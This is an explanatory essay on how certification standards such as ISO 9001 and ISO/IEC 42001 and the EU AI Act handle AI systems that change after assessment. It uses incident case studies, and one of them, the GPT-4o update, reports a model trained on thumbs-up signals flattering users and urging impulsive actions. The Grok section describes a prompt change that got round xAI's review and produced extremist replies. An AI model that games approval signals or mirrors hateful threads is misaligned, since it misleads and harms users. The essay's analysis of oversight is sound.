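# Management system standards and AI systems that change after certification

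## How control-cycle standards work and how AI systems change

A management system standard sets requirements for how an organisation assigns responsibilities, plans and records its work, finds mistakes and keeps them from recurring, but not for how a particular product behaves. The best-known example is ISO 9001, the quality management standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *ISO 9001:2026*, an introduction to the latest edition from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), reports that over one million organisations in 189 countries use the standard. Other management system standards cover food safety, information security and, since 2023, artificial intelligence. To show outsiders that it follows such a standard, an organisation can hire a certification body, whose auditors examine the organisation's procedures and records and, if satisfied, issue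 a certificate.

Certification bodies issue a certificate on a particular day. A retailer that holds one might run an assistant on its website that answers customers' questions about deliveries and refunds. Three months later, the assistant might answer the same questions differently because the model's supplier has released a new version, or because someone has rewritten the help page the assistant takes its answers from. It is then unclear what a customer or regulator can still infer from the certificate. Part of the difficulty is that the usual method for handling change was developed in factories, where a product stays the same until somebody decides to alter it.

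### Plan, do, check, act

Management system standards rest on a repeated loop called the control cycle. ISO's *Quality management systems* (2007), the draft of the fourth edition of ISO 9001, gives the usual wording for its four steps. In the "Plan" step, the organization sets objectives and the processes needed to reach them. In "Do", it carries out the processes. In "Check", it monitors and measures processes and product against the objectives and requirements, and reports the results. In "Act", it takes steps to improve, and then the cycle repeats.

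*Circling Back* (Moen and Norman, 2010) traces the control cycle to Walter Shewhart, a pioneer of statistical quality control. In a 1939 book, Shewhart described mass production as specification, production and inspection, and argued that these steps should run in a circle. He compared them with framing a hypothesis, running an experiment and testing the hypothesis. W. Edwards Deming, who had edited the lectures behind the book, presented a four-step version at a seminar in Japan in 1950: design the product, make it, sell it, then test it in service and find out what users think. Japanese executives recast this as plan-do-check-act, though the account of their role rests on a 1986 book by Masaaki Imai and nobody knows which executives were involved.

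In a 1990 letter to Moen, Deming called the result a "corruption" and insisted on plan-do-study-act. This account comes from Deming's side of the dispute, since Moen assisted at some seventy of his seminars. The disagreement was about more than wording. Moen and two co-authors later added a requirement that the planning step include a prediction. They argued that it is not enough to find that a change brought an improvement in one test; one must be able to predict whether it will do so under the different conditions of the future. Operators of AI systems usually can't take that prediction for granted, as factory operators often can.

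ISO 9001 came out of defence procurement. According to *The history and future of ISO 9001*, a paper from the British standards body BSI, the Ministry of Defence drove the creation of BS 5750, which specified how a manufacturer should manage production "instead of looking at what was manufactured". ISO adopted BS 5750 as ISO 9001 in 1987 and rewrote it in 2000 around processes and continual improvement.

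The control cycle would apply, for example, if a kettle maker wanted to fit a cheaper thermostat. Under the 2007 draft, the firm would have to identify and record the design change, then review, verify, validate and approve it before implementing it. Verification checks that the new design meets the specification, and validation checks that the kettle works for its intended use. The review has to cover the effect on other parts and on kettles already delivered. After that the design is fixed again, and the factory's job is to make every kettle like the one the firm tested.

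This works for kettles because a kettle does not change once it is boxed, and the firm that alters the design also has the duty to check it. Kettles of one design are all alike and do the same job, so a test on a few carries over to the rest. For harder cases, where a firm cannot check the output afterwards and faults appear only in use (welding is the textbook example), the draft required the firm to validate the process in advance and to arrange for revalidation.

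Later editions cover more kinds of change. In a guidance paper on the 2015 edition, ISO (2019) lists separate clauses on changes to the management system, to operations, to a design under development, and to production or service provision. The clause on operations also requires an organisation to review the consequences of unintended changes, which could include changes in a product that nobody decided to make. But the organisation chooses how tightly to control each change. ISO advises ranking changes by risk and by their impact on customers, and accepts that some may need no formal action. The current edition came out in September 2026. Brunato calls it "an evolution, not a revolution" in *ISO 9001:2026 Published on September 16, 2026*, though ANSI reports reinforced requirements on changes to the management system.

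### Certifying an organisation, certifying a product, complying with the law

A certificate to ISO 9001 concerns an organisation. IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by ISO and an association of the national bodies that vouch for certifiers, is plain on the point: the standard defines requirements for a management system, "not for its products". The certificate should give confidence that the organisation can consistently supply what customers and the law require. It does not guarantee that every item conforms, and it does not imply that anyone has certified the product. (A general document, IAF's *Expected Outcomes of Management Systems Certification* (2019), has since replaced this statement.)

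In product certification, somebody tests the product, or a sample of it, against a specification for that product. Legal compliance is also separate from management system certification. IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Certification to ISO 22000*, on the food safety standard, warns against inferring either from a management system certificate. A certified dairy may still have to recall its cheese, and its certifier has not verified that it complies with all food law.

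The certification timetable fits this focus on the organisation. Certificates run on a three-year cycle, as European Accreditation's *Question 51.7 Certification Documents and Consistency with Recertification Cycle* (2026) confirms, with shorter surveillance audits in between. The terms of TÜV NORD CERT, a German certifier, require these audits at least once per calendar year, and clients preparing for them must report "major changes to the management system and processes". A new model behind the retailer's assistant need not be a major change to either, because the retailer still plans, records and reviews its work as before and only the product has changed. So three months later, the certificate is about as good a sign as it was on the day of issue that the retailer has a working way of managing its AI, though it was never evidence about any particular answer the assistant gives.

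European product-safety law regulates the product itself. Before supplying a product, the manufacturer must establish that it meets the legal requirements through a conformity assessment, which the manufacturer or an outside body carries out, depending on the product. The manufacturer then affixes the CE mark, monitors the product's performance in use, and repeats the process if later changes amount to a new product. CMS's *2022 Blue Guide*, a law firm's summary of the official guide to these rules, adds that anyone who modifies a product enough for it to count as new takes on the duties of an original manufacturer, while ordinary maintenance mostly falls outside the rules.

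The EU AI Act takes the same approach. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it under its own authority. A retailer that builds an assistant on a rented model and runs it under its own name can be both. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), a draft European standard written for the Act, states that a system must comply when the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The draft defines "quality" as compliance with the Act, whereas in ISO 9001 the term includes customers' expectations.

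For high-risk systems, those whose purpose bears on people's safety or rights, the first conformity assessment sets a baseline for judging later changes. This baseline is the system as assessed, with its documented purpose and limits. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, points out that providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to draw the first assessment, because its breadth determines who bears the burden of reassessment later. A general-purpose chat system that never went through a conformity assessment has no such baseline. The retailer's assistant would usually have none either, because answering questions about refunds is not on the Act's high-risk list. The assistant serves here only as an example of how the process works.

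### Where an AI system can change

The model is the trained network. The AI system is the model together with its prompts, data sources, tools, filters and interface. The AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was written with changes to such systems in mind. CMS's *Managing AI*, a commentary on the 2023 draft, lists systems that can "change their behaviour through use" among the reasons for having a standard. AI systems also change in other ways.

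Most obviously, a developer can change the model by retraining it on newer data, fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples, perhaps the retailer's own past conversations) or replacing it. If the retailer rents its model, the supplier makes the change, and the retailer learns of it from a release note or from complaints. CERRE gives invented examples involving a tool that screens job applicants. In one, the vendor replaces the tool's general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly affects accuracy. In another, the employer's personnel department only retrains the tool on the last twelve months of applications, and performance may still shift slightly between demographic groups. In both cases, the user sees the same tool giving different results. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) uses the term in its title for the resulting problem, in which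 even expert users cannot explain why the current version gives a different output from the previous version for the same input.

The retailer controls the parts around the model and may change them every week. The prompt contains standing instructions, and one added sentence ("offer a voucher before a refund") affects every later conversation. If the assistant looks up passages in the retailer's help pages, a colleague in the legal department who edits the returns policy changes the assistant's answers, possibly without knowing that the assistant reads that page. A tool that connects the assistant to the payment system can turn a mistaken promise of a refund into a payment. Some assistants also have a memory of notes from earlier conversations that feed into later ones, so the system's own activity changes it, a problem that grows with AI agents. The retailer can see most of these changes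 if it keeps logs, but the model's supplier generally cannot, and the auditor sees them at the next visit, if at all. CERRE describes a similar case in which the personnel department uses the vendor's own settings screen to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist, which may change the risk even though nobody has touched the code or the training data.

Safeguards can change separately from the model. The assistant might have a filter that screens its replies, a cap on the refunds it may grant, and a rule that passes some conversations to a person. If the retailer finds that the filter blocks genuine complaints about burns from a faulty kettle and relaxes it, a test of the model alone would give the same scores as before. The engineer who moved the threshold would know about the change, but customers would find out only if a bad reply got through.

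A change to human oversight may leave no technical trace. Suppose staff approve every large refund that the assistant proposes, and in December the retailer halves the number of staff on this task, so each proposal now gets a few seconds of attention. Managers would know about the staffing cut, but an engineer comparing software versions would find no change. Ferrario and Hatherley rightly include revised oversight roles among the changes that can affect conformity under the AI Act, because the reviewers were part of the reason for thinking the system safe.

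Finally, the assistant can stay the same while the conditions around it change. For example, the retailer opens in Portugal or starts selling electric bicycles, and customers ask questions that nobody asked during testing. Drift is a shift in a system's behaviour or accuracy over time, whether or not anyone deliberately changed the system. Ferrario and Hatherley describe how engineers look for one common cause, a change in the input data, by comparing recent inputs with reference data, often the data used to train the current model. Engineers measure how much the two distributions differ and raise an alarm when the difference passes a set threshold. They often respond by retraining the model, so a change in the data leads to a change in the model. Fixed thresholds tend to work badly where conditions keep changing, so some engineers let the threshold adapt. This seems to carry its own risk,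 because a threshold that adjusts to gradual change may never trigger the alarm.

The incoming data may also shift because somebody updated a different system. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another, from a different vendor, monitors patients on the ward and uses that estimate to set its alarm threshold. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patients, which improves accuracy for the elderly. The vendor had declared the change in advance, so the update looks acceptable when considered alone. But the ward system was validated against the old scores and may now perform worse, even though it hasn't changed. This kind of dependency is ordinary, and the retailer's assistant could depend on a bank's fraud score in the same way.

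Engineers can detect some of these changes by recording the configuration, the full set of parts and settings that determine a system's behaviour, and comparing it with an earlier record. The comparison would show a new model version, an edited prompt or a relaxed filter. It would probably miss the smaller review team and would certainly miss the Portuguese customers. Even a complete record may not help the people who rely on the system. Ferrario and Hatherley observe that users may not have time to read the documents containing the information, or may find it too technical to act on. They also reject telling everyone about every update, which would make the few changes that matter harder to notice.

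### Four questions for any scheme

Standards, laws and change plans deal with changes to AI systems in different ways. They differ in what the assessor assesses, which may be an organisation, a model, or a whole AI system in a particular use. They also differ in which changes reopen the assessment, who decides whether a given change does, and what happens when small changes add up.

The third question matters because whoever makes a change often also classifies it, and has to spend money and time on any reassessment. ISO 9001 lets the organisation rank its own changes. However, an outside assessor could not realistically review every edited prompt, and Ferrario and Hatherley argue that stopping updates altogether would leave systems unfit for changing conditions. Any workable scheme therefore has to trust someone to handle minor changes.

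Minor changes can add up. Suppose the retailer accepts any change that lowers the assistant's accuracy by no more than one percentage point from the previous version. Ten accepted changes can then reduce accuracy from 95% to 85%. If the retailer instead applies the same limit to the difference between each version and the assessed baseline, the second one-point drop fails. A kettle maker could make the same mistake, but the losses would build up more slowly because it might redesign its thermostat only twice in ten years, while the retailer can edit its prompt ten times in a month.

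## Three deployed chatbots whose behaviour changed

In 2025 OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each had to explain why a chatbot already in public use had begun to behave differently. OpenAI had retrained its model, and xAI had changed its chatbot's instructions. The systems serving Anthropic's models had developed faults, though the company had not changed the models themselves. Almost everything outsiders know about the causes comes from the companies' own accounts, which are detailed but hard to check.

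### GPT-4o: a retrained model

In the year after OpenAI put its GPT-4o model into ChatGPT in May 2024, the company released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For each update, engineers first train the model on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The choice and weighting of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

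The April 2025 update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. One of the changes had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This explanation is plausible because people often click thumbs-up on an answer that agrees with them, but OpenAI reported no experiment that isolated the new signal.

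OpenAI had checked the model in several ways before release. Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths and coding, generally looked good. The results also looked good in the A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new model and the company looks at their ratings and usage. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and an over-agreeable model can pass such tests. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process included no test for sycophancy.

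OpenAI therefore had good numbers but also a vague unease about the update. It shipped the update anyway, and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test could hardly have settled whether the unease was justified, because it relied partly on thumbs-up clicks, which the new reward signal had trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to please people would do well on both the reward signal and the test.

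The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the model's standing instructions (the system prompt) to limit the damage. On Monday it started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account.

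OpenAI then changed its release process. It committed to treating behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results look good. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early-access phase for some releases, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected few people to notice it.

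A milder case followed within months. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Investigators found the source in training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, a reward signal meant to encourage playful language favoured answers with creature words. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The habit also grew in answers without the Nerdy instructions, probably in part because engineers reused the model's own answers as training data.

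OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal. This was too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training and developed the same habit, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress it. OpenAI had rewarded the behaviour under one setting and got it under others. The goblins harmed nobody, but the same thing could happen with a worse habit.

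### Grok: changed instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok that replies to people who tag it in posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone altered the prompt of this reply bot so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted. xAI called the change unauthorised but did not disclose who had made it, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) points out. The company restored the earlier prompt, apparently within two days.

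It was the second such episode in a few months. PolitiFact reports that in February users had discovered that somebody had manipulated Grok so that it would not name Musk when asked who spreads misinformation. xAI blamed that change on a former OpenAI employee, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*.

xAI already had a review process for prompt changes in May, and whoever made the change got round it. Its statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, promised further checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review. The company also set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems miss, and began publishing Grok's system prompts on the software-sharing site GitHub, where anyone could inspect each change.

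These controls did not prevent a worse incident. Late on 7 July xAI released an update to the code behind the reply bot, and the next day Grok praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". The company noticed that morning and temporarily took the bot offline. It said the update had been active for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes an apology in which xAI blamed "deprecated code" (old code due for removal) for making Grok susceptible to extremist views in other people's posts.

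To find the cause, xAI's engineers used ablation, removing parts of the instructions to see how the answers changed. They identified three passages, which Willison (2025) quotes on his software blog. The first told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to pick up the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply, and the third told it to answer like a human and keep things engaging. The second and third would look harmless to most reviewers, but matching the tone of a thread full of hate speech means producing more hate speech. xAI found that Grok gave matching the tone priority over responding responsibly or refusing.

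In another post, Willison observed that the passages xAI blamed were not among the prompts it had published on GitHub. Publishing prompts, xAI's main transparency measure from May, therefore covered only some of the instructions that reached the model.

xAI had also been deliberately changing Grok's politics. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarises the newspaper's tests, which put political questions to successive versions of Grok. By 6 July xAI had told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers, and by 11 July its updates had moved the answers further right on more than half the questions, especially those on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. xAI made most of these shifts through small edits to the prompt, which are quick and cheap. A stricter rule on who may edit the prompt would address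 the May incident, but it would not prevent changes that the company's leaders wanted.

### Claude: faults in the servers

Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and tries to make the answers equally good on all of them. In August and early September 2025, users complained that the answers were getting worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's post-mortem, which found three separate faults.

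The first problem sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4. The second was a wrong setting on servers with Google's chips, which put odd characters or broken code into some answers. It began on 25 August and lasted until 28 August for two Opus models and 2 September for Sonnet 4. The third was a bug in the compiler, the software that translates a model's operations into instructions for the chip. It disrupted the step that picks out the most probable next words, and it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

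Anthropic's incident notices, *Model output quality* (2025), give slightly different dates. One bug lasted from 5 August to 4 September and grew worse from 29 August, and another lasted from 26 August to 5 September. By these dates, the first bug began about four weeks before Anthropic opened a public incident. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs, and admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

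The delay arose partly because each fault produced different symptoms on different hardware at different rates. If one request in a hundred goes to a faulty server, a test of 500 questions would hit the fault about five times, and the resulting dip in the score would look like chance. Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. If so, nobody had decided to change the models' behaviour, and an engineer comparing a model with the version tested at launch would have found the two identical.

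Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, run in more places, and better tools for investigating users' reports without compromising their privacy. Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News quoted by InfoQ, criticised the company for simply relying more on evaluations of the whole model. He noted an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of software at a time.

A comparable incident in the spring of 2026 suggests that unit tests would not have been enough either. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code, the company's programming tool:

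- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long waits made the tool seem frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence on most tasks. It reversed the decision on 7 April after complaints.
- On 26 March it released a change meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude carried on with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
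- On 16 April it added a prompt instruction to keep most final answers under 100 words and the text between steps under 25. Weeks of testing had found no loss of quality. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The second change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Its fault appeared only in stale sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) saw no change, because all three faults were in the product around the model. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's prompt and checks the effect of each line by removing it. For changes that might reduce quality, it also plans longer trial periods and gradual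 rollouts.

### Measuring drift from outside

Companies publish post-mortems for the incidents they notice. Researchers have to test hosted models from outside to find out how often the models change in general.

The best-known early attempt to measure such changes is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. They put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. They also checked how often the same version gave a different answer when asked again. As *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes, this happened in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases, too rarely to explain the drop.

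The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had measured a change in behaviour, which readers had mistaken for a loss of capability. If a model cannot test for primes and switches from usually guessing "prime" to usually guessing "composite", its score can change greatly without any loss of ability. They seem right about capability, but a firm's software that depends on the answers stops working either way. The study also compared two versions that OpenAI presented as different, so it could not show whether a single version stays the same.

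*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) addressed that second question. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The researchers sent the one-letter prompt "x" every hour, asked for a single token and recorded these log probabilities, which fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model because servers process requests in batches and spread them over different chips. To allow for this, the researchers averaged each token's log probability over 24 requests and again over the next 24, then calculated the mean absolute difference across tokens. In laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It would cost about 14 cents a year per model, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that compare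 the text of answers.

They followed 189 endpoints, the addresses at which a provider serves a particular model, for more than four months. They counted a change only if the score rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and passed a fixed minimum. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host. They found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

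Nobody confirmed the changes. Two of the hosting companies, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The method cannot distinguish a new model from a new chip, or an improvement from a deterioration. It tests for shifts in an average, so a fault like Anthropic's, which affected a small share of requests, would probably be hard to detect.

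More recent results suggest larger changes but are harder to interpret. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites work by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. OpenAI can redirect that API name to newer versions, so the change may have come from an ordinary update.

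*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a change in a dated version of GPT-4o, which is supposed to stay fixed. The same experiment, run eight times in each month, found a strong effect in May 2026 and an effect of exactly zero in every June run. The paper calls a silent update "the only plausible explanation". That is too strong, because a fault in the experiment's software could also produce eight exact zeros. Chauvin and colleagues had detected no change in the same version between June and December 2025.

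Outsiders can't settle such cases because they can't check which system is answering them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer versioned names, but none lets outsiders verify that the named system is the one in the published safety evaluation. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months. None of the seven companies that also run a consumer chatbot discloses which dated version the chatbot is using at a given time. Six of the nine have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. One person did the scoring, although a second audited the evidence. Verification seems technically possible, at least for open models. The hosting company Replicate labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so a customer can later confirm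 that the version is identical.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change that can happen while a product keeps its name. In "version drift", the provider keeps the same model but changes how the model is delivered, as with Anthropic's servers. In "product drift", the provider replaces or removes the model. In both cases, an earlier audit no longer describes what people are using, and the audit result doesn't show that it is out of date.

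### Update opacity

People who rely on a system face a version of the same problem. Joshua Hatherley introduced the term "update opacity" for not knowing why a new version answers differently from the old one. This is distinct from the familiar complaint that AI systems are black boxes. A doctor may not know how a diagnostic tool works but may have learned over two years that it gives too many warnings about elderly patients, so she sensibly discounts those warnings. If an update corrects the fault and nobody tells her, her habit becomes dangerous, even though the tool has improved.

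Ferrario and Hatherley describe three ways this can happen. Information about a change may not exist in usable form because nobody kept adequate records. It may exist but be inaccessible to the user, as it was for anyone trying to understand Grok through its published prompts. Or the user may have it but lack the time or expertise to use it. Users of GPT-4o had little information to begin with, and OpenAI conceded that its release notes had not described the changes in enough detail.

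A system can change over time, and two copies of it can also differ at the same moment. Anthropic's faults caused both. Two people could ask Claude the same question on the same afternoon and get answers of different quality because their requests had gone to different servers. Chatbots also usually choose their words partly at random, so one worse answer may be due to chance. Anthropic itself found the first complaints about Claude Code hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

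Hatherley proposes keeping a model's documentation up to date throughout its life, and constraining updates so that its behaviour stays continuous where that matters. Constraining updates would help the doctor more, because she would not have to read anything. But it requires the developer to know which behaviour people rely on, and OpenAI said it had only recently recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

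### What a control process would need

In April 2025 OpenAI had many tests, but none for the property that changed. Adding a sycophancy test afterwards deals with sycophancy, but it would not have caught the goblin behaviour. No list of properties will be complete, so the more important reform is probably allowing testers' misgivings to block a launch. It also helps if some tests are independent of the signals used in training. Whether a certified management system would have led OpenAI to take either precaution depends on how much such a system leaves to the organisation's own judgement.

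Grok needed controls on its prompts. At a minimum, no one person should be able to change the live instructions alone, and reviewers should see the full text that reaches the model, including anything old code adds. They also need to test that text in realistic conditions, such as a hostile thread on X, because they can't tell how the model will behave there just by reading an instruction to match the tone.

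Anthropic's server faults show the need to detect unintended changes. Most control processes start when somebody proposes a change, but nobody had proposed these. To catch them, the company would have had to test the live service continuously on each type of hardware and treat users' complaints as evidence from the beginning.

Firms that rent a model can do some of this themselves. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that they use "compatibility gates", automatic tests that block a supplier's update if the results fall below set standards. For the retailer with the refund assistant, a gate would work only if the supplier announces the update and keeps the old version available in the meantime. To catch a silent change or a faulty server, the retailer would have to ask the live assistant the same refund questions every day.

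## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying the organisation

OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic all added checks to their release processes after something went wrong. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to set up such checks beforehand. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its sister body for electrical standards, published the standard in December 2023. It applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, so both the retailer with the refund assistant and the company that supplies its model could seek a certificate. In March 2026 the European standards body CEN adopted the text unchanged.

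The introduction to the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), names systems that learn continuously as a concern. GPT-4o and Grok did not change through continuous learning, but the standard's clauses on change cover their cases too. Several of these clauses come from a template that ISO uses for all its recent management system standards, with identical clause numbers, titles and core text. Much of what the standard requires about change was therefore not written with AI in mind.

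### What the clauses require

Clause 6.3 covers changes to the management system. URM Consulting's *ISO 27001*, a guide to the information security standard, which shares ISO/IEC 42001's template, quotes the whole requirement: when an organisation determines that its system needs changing, "the changes shall be carried out in a planned manner". ISO/IEC 42001 applies this sentence to the AI management system. The clause would apply if the retailer abolished its AI review board or gave the board's powers to the legal department, but not if it retrained the assistant.

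Clause 8.1, on operations, covers changes to the AI itself. The organisation must control planned changes, review the consequences of unintended ones, and act against any harm where necessary. For the retailer, an approved edit to the prompt is a planned change, and a supplier's unannounced update is an unintended one. This broad duty would have applied to every incident at the three companies. However, an organisation can only review an unintended change that it has noticed, so much depends on how well it monitors its systems. Clause 9.1 requires this monitoring but lets the organisation choose the methods.

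Clauses 8.2 and 8.4 require the organisation to repeat its risk assessment and its impact assessment at planned intervals or when significant changes occur. The risk assessment covers what could stop the organisation from achieving its objectives or cause undesired effects. The impact assessment is a formal, documented process for identifying and addressing the effects of an AI system on individuals, groups and societies. If the retailer let its assistant offer vouchers, the risk assessment might cover how much money the assistant could give away by mistake, and the impact assessment whether customers who write poor English get worse offers.

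Annex A lists more specific measures, which the standard calls controls. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, counts 38 of them under nine objectives. The contents list of the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), includes controls that cover a system's life cycle: requirements, design, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, technical documentation, and event logs. Other controls deal with reporting concerns internally, communicating incidents, and dividing responsibilities between the organisation, its suppliers and its customers.

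The US standards agency NIST has matched the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 against its own voluntary framework for AI risk. NIST matches the framework's guidance on monitoring a system's behaviour in production to clause 9.1 and the controls on monitoring and event logs. It matches the guidance on contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party AI only to the controls on suppliers and on allocating responsibilities. The retailer's best protection against a bad model update would therefore probably be its contract with the supplier.

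An organisation does not have to adopt all 38 controls. It writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies what it has included and left out. It can also add its own controls.

The remaining clauses make up the "check" and "act" parts of the control cycle. The organisation audits itself or pays someone else to do it, top management reviews the results, and staff deal with any nonconformity (a failure to fulfil a requirement). The standard defines corrective action as removing the cause of a nonconformity and preventing its recurrence. Restoring the previous version of GPT-4o would not have met this definition, because the release process that let the bad version through would have remained. OpenAI's later decision to let behavioural problems block a launch is much closer to what the clause requires.

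### Who decides that a change is significant

ISO/IEC 42001 defines 26 terms but not "significant change", so the organisation decides what counts as one. ISO/IEC 42005, a companion standard on impact assessments, gives examples. According to CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, these are changes in use, in data or in the legal context. They leave open whether a new prompt or a new model version counts.

The organisation also sets the boundaries of its management system and writes the criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. ISO/IEC lets it apply the requirements with a "risk-based approach", controlling some uses of AI more tightly than others.

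One company could treat every new model version as a significant change, while another could treat only a change of purpose as significant, and both could conform to the standard. The second company could replace its model five times between planned impact assessments without repeating the assessment, and it would also choose the interval between them.

An outside auditor has some power to object, because the rules require certification bodies to ensure that a client's risk assessment adequately reflects its activities. But the auditor must record any nonconformity against a specific requirement and identify the evidence. Without a threshold in the standard, the auditor would have to argue that the company's own risk assessment shows its threshold to be too high. That would be straightforward if the company had ignored an obviously dangerous change, but much harder if it sincerely thought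 an update was minor.

Clauses 8.2 and 8.4 also set no baseline for judging whether a change is significant, so a company may compare each version with the one before. The retailer's ten small losses of accuracy could then each be judged insignificant. The periodic reassessment might catch the combined loss if whoever carries it out checks the original figures.

### How an organisation gets its certificate

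An organisation first defines the scope of the certification, which might be the whole company or a single product line. It then hires a certification body, ideally one that a national accreditation body has checked. NABCB, India's accreditation body, publishes the checklist it uses to check certification bodies, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The checklist reproduces the general rules for certifying management systems, ISO/IEC 17021-1, and the additional rules for AI in ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO/IEC (2025) published in July.

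The first audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors study the documents to understand how the organisation has designed its management system and whether it is ready for a full audit. In stage 2 they check that the system works in practice and that the organisation "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". They interview people, observe processes and read records. They look at samples, and must say so in a disclaimer in their report. Someone other than the auditors then decides whether to grant the certificate.

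The certificate lasts three years. The first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months of the certification decision, and a fuller recertification audit takes place in the third year. A surveillance audit need not cover the whole system, but it must include internal audits, complaints, earlier nonconformities, operational control and "review of any changes".

ISO/IEC 42006 mostly adds requirements about the auditors. Each needs 24 hours of audit training and at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, including or alongside at least one year related to AI systems. The audit team as a whole must understand machine learning and software development, and be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. A team leader normally needs experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but for up to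 two years after the year of publication, three information security audits are enough. This concession is sensible for a new field, but it means that some early audits may have leaders who know much more about access controls than about how a model can change.

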